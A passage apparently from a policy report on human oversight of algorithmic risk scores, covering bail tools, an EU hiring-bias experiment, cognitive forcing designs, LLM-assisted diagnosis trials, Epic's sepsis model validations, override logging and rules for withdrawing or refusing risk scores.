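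He also thinks the rules do harm by making a flawed tool seem safe to adopt. An agency can answer critics by saying a person makes the final decision, then blame that person when something goes wrong. The *Loomis* decision supports this part of his argument, because Wisconsin's justices approved the use of COMPAS without being able to evaluate the research on it.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

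Green's evidence is stronger against the typical reviewer than against human review in general. A few of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city seemed to improve on the score, but a legislature can't assume that every agency will hire people like them. Green's proposal to ask each agency for evidence about its own reviewers addresses this problem.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

In an online experiment, the European Commission's research service tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct a discriminatory tool (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

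The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, to represent job performance, and received money and chose how much to return, to represent repaying a loan. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI considered gender and nationality, and it favored men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The "fair" AI did not consider either.

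Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, either without AI or with advice from one of the two kinds of AI. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each fact had affected an applicant's grade, so a professional could see that a man had gained points for being male and a woman had lost points for being female.

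Professionals working without AI slightly favored women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, and they favored men when they used the generic AI. The generic AI also influenced choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

The overseers didn't follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. One account from the Commission's own policy team emphasizes that the overseers largely ignored the advice (EU Policy Lab, 2024), while another emphasizes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

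Both descriptions can be right, because a weak influence can still change which group is chosen more often. For example, professionals without AI might choose the woman in 52 of 100 pairs of a man and a woman. If a biased AI switched 5 of those choices to the man, they would choose the woman in only 47.

The experiment compared people using a biased AI with people using none. It didn't test the AI deciding alone, so it doesn't show that oversight was useless. The generic AI strongly favored men and the professionals often didn't follow its advice, so the outcome was probably less biased than if the AI had decided alone. But a company that added this AI to its existing process would have introduced discrimination against women.

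The professionals could also have earned more by always following either AI, but they often didn't, and their average earnings were no higher than without AI. The advice still made their choices more discriminatory. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. A duty to appoint an overseer won't prevent discrimination if that person thinks the job is to find the most profitable candidate.

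### What reviewers need

Defenders of human review can reply that these professionals had little chance to do it well. They saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI had used, so they could add only their own preferences. They couldn't question applicants or learn whether their choices had been good. In the interviews, participants complained about this lack of feedback and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They thought their strength was judging a candidate's particular situation, but the experiment gave them no way to do that.

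Extra information seemed to help some of the mid-Atlantic bail judges and mislead others, so a reviewer also needs some way to learn which information matters.

Giving reviewers enough time is easier, but expensive. If an insurer's software proposes 240 denials a day, one physician reviewing them all in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, she can do only 24, so the insurer has to employ ten physicians or propose far fewer denials. An insurer that bought the software to save on staff will be reluctant to do either, and few of these laws specify how long a review should take.

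A reviewer's authority to override scores can also be nominal. Under a cap on overrides like Virginia's, she may reach the limit before she has corrected every error.

Human review can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with preventing bias. Someone who loses a job may reasonably want a person to hear her side and answer for the decision. Even if her employer owes her that hearing, providing it doesn't justify using an inaccurate score.

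A regulator could check for these conditions by asking how long reviewers spend on each case, which records they open, and what happens to staff who often disagree with the score. The override rate alone wouldn't show whether reviewers were reading the files.

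## Ordering and designing the moment of decision

A law can require a judge or doctor to review a score, but whoever designs the form or screen decides when she sees it and what she has to do before acting on it. Some designs make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they can also make people less likely to follow correct advice. Researchers have tested most of these designs on written cases or online volunteers, not on real decisions.

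### Judging before seeing the score

When a nurse examines a patient and writes down a 20 percent chance of deterioration before opening the score, her estimate is based only on what she observed. If the score is 60 percent, the gap gives her a reason to look again. If she had seen the score first, she might have examined the patient expecting trouble, and her opinion would have added less to the score. The hospital can also check whether nurses' final estimates are better than their first ones.

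But a first estimate can be hard to give up. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI system's triage recommendations more readily when these matched their own judgment. People who accept advice only when they already agree with it become more confident without correcting any mistakes.

Committing to a good answer also doesn't fully prevent people from changing it for a worse one. In one of Green and Chen's experiments on bail predictions, participants did best when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. Noti and Chen (2022) reanalyzed the data in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* and found that when a participant's first prediction was better than the algorithm's, seeing the algorithm's made it worse 32 percent of the time.

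Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They gave 70 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's analysis.

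Physicians who answered first averaged 75 percent before seeing the AI's analysis and 82 percent afterward, though some of that gain may come from thinking about each case twice. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85 percent. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

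The AI averaged 87 percent on its own, so anything that made physicians rely on it more would tend to raise their scores, and the researchers didn't plant errors in its advice. The trial therefore shows how much judging first might lower scores when advice is good, but provides little evidence of how well it protects people when advice is bad. Even with this advice, among physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and rose in 52.

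The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had received them first, compared with 3 percent when it hadn't. The researchers had told it to disregard the physician's answer. Some physicians who judged first were therefore getting their own opinion back as a second opinion, which may explain part of the AI-first group's advantage. A fixed formula such as the PSA doesn't have this problem, because it gives the same score whatever the judge has written. A hospital that uses a chatbot could have it finish its analysis before giving it the doctor's.

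### Prompts and delays

Designers can also make advice harder to accept quickly. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions and borrowed the idea from checklists and "time-outs" in medicine and aviation.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people online to look at photos of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested and explained a replacement, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the cases. In some rounds the suggestion appeared immediately. In others, participants had to click a button to see it, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

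| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants picked the right ingredient roughly 72 percent of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and roughly 67 percent of the time with a forcing design. This suggests that doing worse when the AI was right offset most of their improvement when it was wrong. Even with a forcing design, participants did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

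Participants found the forcing designs slightly more complex to use. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often find the designs that most reduce over-reliance to be frustrating or cumbersome. A 30-second wait would also take up at least a tenth of a bail hearing in the mid-Atlantic city, and a judge who knew the delay was artificial might spend it reading the next file.

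*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites the test closest to a real risk score, an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among participants who didn't enjoy demanding mental work. One possible reason is that people who pause still can't tell from a patient's file whether he will become violent, whereas they can spot bread the AI missed in a photo of a meal.

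### A traffic light for each recommendation

A prompt would interfere less with good advice if it appeared mainly when the advice was bad. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt of this kind on 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations.

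One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a nudge, meaning a feature that steers attention without limiting choices. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with an accuracy rating and a red, orange or green light for each recommendation. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's record of the trial, the rating was the average confidence of three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy and green only if the average was 100 percent.

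Qazi and colleagues report in the abstract of their preprint that physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That figure combines all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the nudge also made physicians reject more correct advice. A gain of 20 points on the three flawed cases and a loss of 5 points on the other three would produce nearly the same average. In a clinic where one recommendation in ten was wrong, those effects would lower the average score by 2.5 points. If the nudge instead had no effect on scores when the advice was correct, it would raise the average there by about 1.5 points.

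The lights may also work less well on real errors. The researchers wrote the trial's errors themselves, so the three models had a good chance of detecting them. When a language model makes a mistake, similar models may make the same one and rate it green. GPT-5.1 would in effect be rating its own work. Physicians saw the test accuracy and the lights together, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

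### Explanations, ranges and known failures

A designer can remove the recommendation and leave only a description of the risk. A designer can also add reasons for the score, but these help people detect errors only if the reasons for wrong scores look worse than the reasons for right ones.

Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor finds its explanation convincing in 72 of those 80 and in 17 of the other 20. When she finds an explanation convincing, the chance that the tool is right is 72 in 89, or 81 percent, barely above the 80 percent before she read it. If the explanation makes her much more trusting, it has persuaded her but hardly helped her judge whether the tool is right. If only 6 of the 20 wrong answers had convincing explanations, the chance would rise to 72 in 78, or 92 percent, and most of the unconvincing explanations would come with wrong answers.

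*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem unaided. This fits the Jabbour experiment, in which images of what a biased model had relied on did little to restore clinicians' accuracy. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources, which a reader can check against the suggestion, helped people accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones.

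The form of an explanation also affects how people use advice. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, an experiment with 101 American radiologists, a language model's step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, and a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. Withholding part of an explanation to make people think seems less effective than giving the full explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, one on finding the shortest path through a network and the other on correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better.

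A risk score is harder to check on the spot than a spelling correction. An explanation of the score may reveal a wrong fact, but if every fact is right, the listed reasons don't show whether the defendant will return to court.

An explained risk score may raise confidence more than accuracy. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, gave 16 kidney and pregnancy specialists a display that showed how a patient's risk had changed over time and which facts had affected it most. The clinicians became more confident and found the work less demanding, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Senior clinicians explored the underlying data more than junior ones did. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a change in accuracy. If accuracy did not change, the extra confidence is a drawback, because a confident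 doctor has less reason to order another test.

Buçinca and colleagues found no detectable difference when they displayed the AI's confidence alongside its less certain suggestions. Showing a range can still help when it includes the threshold for a decision. Suppose a county restricts people whose risk of offending is above 30 percent, and its data put the rate for a certain score between 20 and 45 percent. A judge who sees that range knows that the score can't settle whether to restrict someone, though she still doesn't know which people with that score will offend.

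Warnings about a risk score's known failures could be more effective if they applied to the case at hand. The warnings that Wisconsin requires for COMPAS describe the tool in general, and similar warnings didn't change bail decisions in an experiment. If a judge saw a notice that the score doesn't account for threats only when a police report mentioned one, she would know to consider the threat herself, and the notice wouldn't affect her trust in scores in other cases.

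### Showing the score only when it may help

Noti and Chen tested software that shows people advice only when it is likely to help. In their experiment, 1,096 people online made 54,800 predictions about whether defendants would break the terms of their release. Participants made their own estimates first. For one group, a second model then controlled whether the algorithm's estimate appeared. The researchers had trained this model on 6,250 earlier predictions to identify when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person.

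The model revealed the estimate in 37 percent of cases, and it chose correctly whether to show or hide it 74 percent of the time. The table gives two measures of the final predictions' accuracy. Both subtract the error from 1, so a perfect score is 1, but the second squares the error first, which penalizes large mistakes relatively more.

| | 1 minus error | 1 minus squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.560 | 0.719 |
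| Advice in randomly chosen cases | 0.578 | 0.755 |
| Advice in every case | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| Advice in cases the model selected | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.603 | 0.801 |

Selected advice beat constant advice on both measures. Advice in random cases did not, so the benefit came from choosing the cases well.

Participants with selected advice missed more violators, though. Noti and Chen counted any prediction above 30 percent as "high risk". Among 1,000 defendants, of whom about 326 would break the terms, participants with constant advice would wrongly rate about 256 as high risk and miss about 136 violators. With selected advice, they would wrongly rate about 154 as high risk and miss about 168 violators. A court that considered a missed violation more than about three times as bad as a false alarm would prefer constant advice.

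Participants also moved 81 percent of the way toward selected advice on average, compared with 32 percent when they saw advice every time. This may be partly because the selected advice was more useful, but even among people who received advice at random, those who saw it less often tended to follow it more. A wrong score that the model did show could therefore do more damage. People might also start to take the absence of a score as approval of their own estimate.

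A court would find this system hard to build. The model has to learn from outcomes, which nobody knows for defendants in jail, so Noti and Chen used only defendants whom courts had released. A defendant might also object that the court had hidden a score that favored him. The benefit could also be small, as it was when researchers looked for the best cases in which to show the PSA report in Dane County.

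The experiment also revealed a weakness in asking for a judgment first. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and participants who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting zero in their own first estimates. People without advice predicted zero 10.5 percent of the time, and these predictions were more accurate than their average. People who received advice only in selected cases predicted zero 11 percent of the time. A nurse who has seen hundreds of scores may likewise write down an "independent" estimate that imitates them.

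### Training and feedback

General training in AI is not enough. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had 20 hours of it and still did much worse when given flawed advice. Some training may even increase deference. In *Receiving Information on Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Psychiatric Services*, a randomized survey experiment, psychiatric staff trusted these systems more after receiving basic information about them. That would help only if the staff had trusted an accurate tool too little.

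*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a more practical exercise, in which 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. They were more accurate with the chatbot, but this before-and-after comparison can't show what the lecture contributed. The exercise lets students see when the chatbot changed their rankings and whether the change was justified.

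Feedback has to be about outcomes. Noti and Chen's participants saw only the algorithm's estimates, never what the defendants did. They learned to predict more like the algorithm but became only slightly better at predicting behavior. A court that sends judges only their override rates would likewise be teaching them to agree with the algorithm more than to predict what defendants will do.

Feedback on overrides should also include the ones that turned out well. Suppose a judge releases 20 people against a tool's advice, and 5 miss court. If 40 percent of people with their scores normally miss court, we would expect 8 to do so. She did better than that, but she may hear only about the 5. The difference between 5 and 8 in 20 cases could be luck, so the court should pool similar overrides by different judges.

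### How less over-reliance can mean less accuracy

Suppose a score is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and in all 20 the decision-maker has information that points to the right answer. She then sees a new prompt to question every score.

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores followed | 76 | 64 |
| Correct scores rejected | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong scores followed | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong scores rejected | 4 | 12 |
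| Right decisions | 80 | 76 |

The prompt cuts over-reliance from 16 cases to 8. But it also leads her to reject 12 more correct scores, so she makes 4 fewer right decisions overall. She would have made more right decisions with the prompt only if she had rejected fewer than 8 additional correct scores.

More generally, let $q$ be the share of scores that are right. Let $b$ be the rise in her rejection rate for wrong scores, and $a$ the rise for correct ones. A safeguard improves accuracy when

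$$(1-q) \times b > q \times a, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \frac{b}{a} > \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

When 80 percent of scores are right, the safeguard has to raise the rejection rate for wrong scores at least four times as much as the rate for correct ones. In the example, the rate rose by 40 percentage points for wrong scores and 15 for correct ones, a ratio of 2.7. For a tool that is right 90 percent of the time, the ratio has to exceed 9. In a trial where half the advice is wrong, as in the nudge trial, any ratio above 1 will make the safeguard look successful.

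The prompt prevents 8 cases of over-reliance and adds 12 of under-reliance, so it could still be worthwhile if each case of over-reliance does more than one and a half times as much harm as a case of under-reliance. That could be true when a score wrongly marks a sick patient as safe to send home.

A trial of any safeguard has to report separately how often people followed correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice, with and without the safeguard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly, which a fall in over-reliance alone doesn't demonstrate.

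The trial also has to report what share of the advice was wrong, so that a hospital or court can redo the calculation with its own tool's error rate. It needs a group that gets no advice, because a safeguard can improve on a bad design and still leave people making worse decisions than they would alone. It should report the time each decision took and the number of errors in each direction, and run long enough to show whether people start clicking through the prompt without reading it.

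Some outcomes in bail courts stay unknown, but researchers can still randomly choose which cases get the safeguard and compare the resulting errors, as they did with the PSA report in Dane County.

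## Testing, monitoring and withdrawing a score

A well-designed screen doesn't fix a score that predicts badly, so a hospital or court also needs checks that don't depend on the nurse or judge who uses the score. It can test the score on its own records, have an outsider repeat the test, state what the score is for, monitor the results, and stop using the score if they are poor. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis score before independent researchers had published a test of it. When researchers tested it, it missed two-thirds of cases. A newer version does better, but more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old one in 2025.

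### How the Epic sepsis model spread

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, and it is hard to recognize early. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets.

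Hospitals could adopt the model easily because it came with software they already had, at no extra charge. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a STAT investigation that found Epic had also paid some health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. Epic replied that the program was voluntary and that a hospital could qualify with another company's sepsis model. The payments rewarded hospitals for installing a model whether or not it worked there, though they don't prove that any hospital chose a bad tool for the money.

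By 2021, Epic's sepsis prediction model had 170 customers, which together ran hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Those customers had accuracy figures from Epic and from health systems that had worked with the company.

### The test at Michigan Medicine

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They applied it to 38,455 hospital stays and counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

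| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model issued alerts in 18 percent of hospital stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents.

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers measured different things, as the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted.

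The old model also used antibiotics as an input, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the score, and the model will seem to have predicted what the doctor already suspected.

Epic answered that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would cause fewer false alarms. This is true, but with a higher threshold the model would also have missed more than 67 percent of the cases. Changing the threshold can't improve how well the model ranks patients.

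In a longer statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers had counted the same 183, all of whom had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time. They were 7 percent of all the patients with sepsis, though some news reports implied they were 7 percent of those clinicians missed. Staff would have had to check 38 patients with alerts to find each of the 183. That might be worthwhile if a check takes two minutes, but much less so if it takes half an hour.

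Epic also said the formula was not secret, because its customers' administrators can see it. But outsiders still need a customer's help to test it, so the public learned about the model's weaknesses only because one customer's researchers were willing to publish a bad result.

Many hospitals don't have researchers who can run such a test. The University of Minnesota reports that in 2023, 61 percent of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44 percent evaluated them for bias.

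### Why each hospital needs its own test

A score that predicts well at one hospital may predict poorly at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier studies of the old Epic sepsis model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses at once.

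Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses machine learning, and hospitals can train it on data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, all of which had trained it this way.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
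| Patients with alerts who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. But a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients with sepsis. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60 percent of patients with sepsis, missing all those whose scores peaked between 14 and 36.

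The last row of the table makes the results less impressive. The new version can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before they had a blood count. At Michigan, this excluded 30 percent of patients with sepsis. The model caught 60 percent of the rest, or about 42 of every 100 patients with sepsis.

The test results are harder to interpret because these hospitals were already acting on the alerts. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompted them to do both, it helped create the case it seemed to predict. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found no change in the number of sepsis cases after the new version came into use.

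Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, avoided it by running the new version for almost six months in 2024 and storing its scores without showing them to anyone. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared those scores with what happened in 198,494 visits.

The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. The model could easily rank them below the sick patients, which raised the overall AUC. The 0.75 is more relevant to a hospital that mainly wants to find sepsis among the patients it admits.

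The same visits included 5,832 cases of sepsis under one standard definition, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under a third, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. A hospital should therefore choose its definition before it looks at the results, so that it can't pick the one that makes the score look best.

Courts seem to do less of this testing than hospitals. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, by HRDAG, an American group of human rights statisticians, says jurisdictions rarely validate pretrial tools locally.

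### Stating what a score is for

Staff need to know which patients and which use a test covered. In April 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared a rival sepsis tool from Bayesian Health for adults in emergency departments and hospitals. Clinicians may use its "Sepsis Risk High" flag alongside their own assessment but not as the only basis for a diagnosis. The clearance documents also list people for whom nobody has validated the tool, including children, maternity patients and anyone who had surgery in the past 90 minutes. A hospital could turn the flag off for those patients instead of relying on nurses to remember the list.

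The tool's FDA clearance doesn't replace a local test. The agency found the tool, which monitors every adult patient, substantially equivalent to an earlier one meant only for patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis and had ordered a blood culture.

Some scores avoid this review. Under guidance from January 2026, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for certain software that predicts future heart trouble from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. Software that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours still needs review.

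A statement of permitted uses should also require a new test whenever the purpose changes. Louisiana's legislature took TIGER, a score used to guide prisoners' treatment, and used it to bar prisoners from parole hearings. Testing how well the score identifies treatment needs would show little about whether it is suitable for deciding who gets a hearing.

### What an override log can show

Once a score is in use, a log of overrides can show problems that are not visible in a single override rate. Suppose a bail court logs 1,000 decisions, 500 for each of two racial groups, and in each group the tool recommends release for 400 defendants and detention for 100.

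| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detained against advice to release | 80 of 400 | 30 of 400 |
| Released against advice to detain | 20 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| All overrides | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 |

The override rate is 20 percent for both groups, but most overrides harm the Black defendants and help the white ones. The court should next check whether differences between the cases justify this. It should also check who made the decisions, because one judge ordering 60 of the 80 detentions would be a different problem from every judge ordering a few.

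The court can then compare the log with outcomes, as in the earlier example of defendants who had found work. If the 70 white defendants released against advice miss court less often than their scores predict, the court should ask why its judges so rarely made such exceptions for Black defendants.

A log of dismissed alerts omits the cases the score failed to flag. At Michigan, it would have included none of the 1,709 patients who had sepsis without an alert. To find such patients, a hospital has to review some stays that had no alert. A random sample of 500 such stays at Michigan would have turned up about 27 cases of sepsis.

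High agreement with the alerts would also have proved little at Michigan. If nurses had gone to the bedside after every alert, they would have agreed with every alert, but the model would still have missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. This would have been over-reliance only if the nurses had also stopped looking for sepsis in patients without alerts.

### Outcomes and withdrawal

Hospitals adopt sepsis scores to save lives, but even an accurate score may fail to do that. Epic told Becker's that sepsis deaths fell by 22 percent at one health system using its model and by 7 percent at another. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that patients were 18 percent less likely to die when clinicians acted on a rival tool's alerts.

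These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. A hospital that installs a sepsis model may also retrain its staff, and clinicians may act fastest on the alerts for patients who are easiest to help. Wong and colleagues did not measure the effect on deaths. A hospital group could get better evidence by introducing the alerts in a few wards at a time, in random order, and comparing deaths in wards with and without them.

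Organizations don't always stop using a score after a study reports bad results. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organizations were using the new version of Epic's model, but more than 100 still used the original. Some may have found that it worked well enough for their patients. But hospitals also come to depend on such tools. Wong and colleagues couldn't run both versions silently because the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care.

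A hospital can write a withdrawal rule before it starts using a model to score patients' risk of sepsis. Suppose the rule requires the model to catch at least 60 percent of sepsis cases. In one month the hospital has 40 cases, and the model catches 20. That rate of 50 percent has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, so the shortfall could easily be due to chance. If the rate is still 50 percent after a year and 480 cases, the standard error is about 2 points and the model has clearly failed. The rule should therefore specify how many cases to wait for, as well as who can switch the model off and how staff will look for sepsis without it.

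Without a deadline, an institution can put off the question indefinitely, as Canada's prison service did in *Ewert v. Canada*.

### Refusing to predict suicide

An institution can also decide that a score shouldn't be used in the first place. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, tells staff not to use risk scales, or sort people into low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment. This is mainly because these methods predict too poorly. NICE tells staff to assess what each person needs and how to keep that person safe.

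Suppose 1,000 people come to a hospital after harming themselves, and 5 of them die by suicide within a year. A scale labels 250 people high risk, including 3 of the 5. Nearly 99 percent of the people labeled high risk do not die by suicide that year. If the hospital treats only the high-risk group, it will not treat two of the five who die.

A false sepsis alert usually leads to an unnecessary check, but a falsely low suicide score could leave someone without treatment. NICE was right to rule out the three risk categories as well as the scales, since a clinician who sorts people by impression could make the same mistakes. Its advice is harder to follow in a clinic with a long waiting list, where staff still have to decide whom to see first.

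### Rules for courts and prisons

Lawmakers have mostly asked for openness and testing. Idaho's 2019 law lets the public inspect the data and documents behind a pretrial risk tool, and lets a defendant see the calculations for his own score. It also bars anyone from using trade secrecy to withhold the documents in a court case. Eric Loomis had none of these rights in Wisconsin. Idaho's law doesn't require anyone to test the tool, but a California law from the same year requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish the results.

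The two laws would work better together, because outsiders could use Idaho's access rules to check the studies California requires. Neither law sets a minimum accuracy below which a court must stop using a tool.

The Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organization, published a voluntary framework in March 2026 that covers more kinds of software and gives agencies steps for choosing and using an AI tool. Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, introduces three examples that the council added in September, including one on software that classifies state prisoners. In them, the council uses hypothetical situations and doesn't approve or reject any product, because the same tool can raise different questions depending on its purpose, the people it affects and the agency's ability to oversee it. An agency that follows the framework will still have to decide what result would make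 it stop using the tool.
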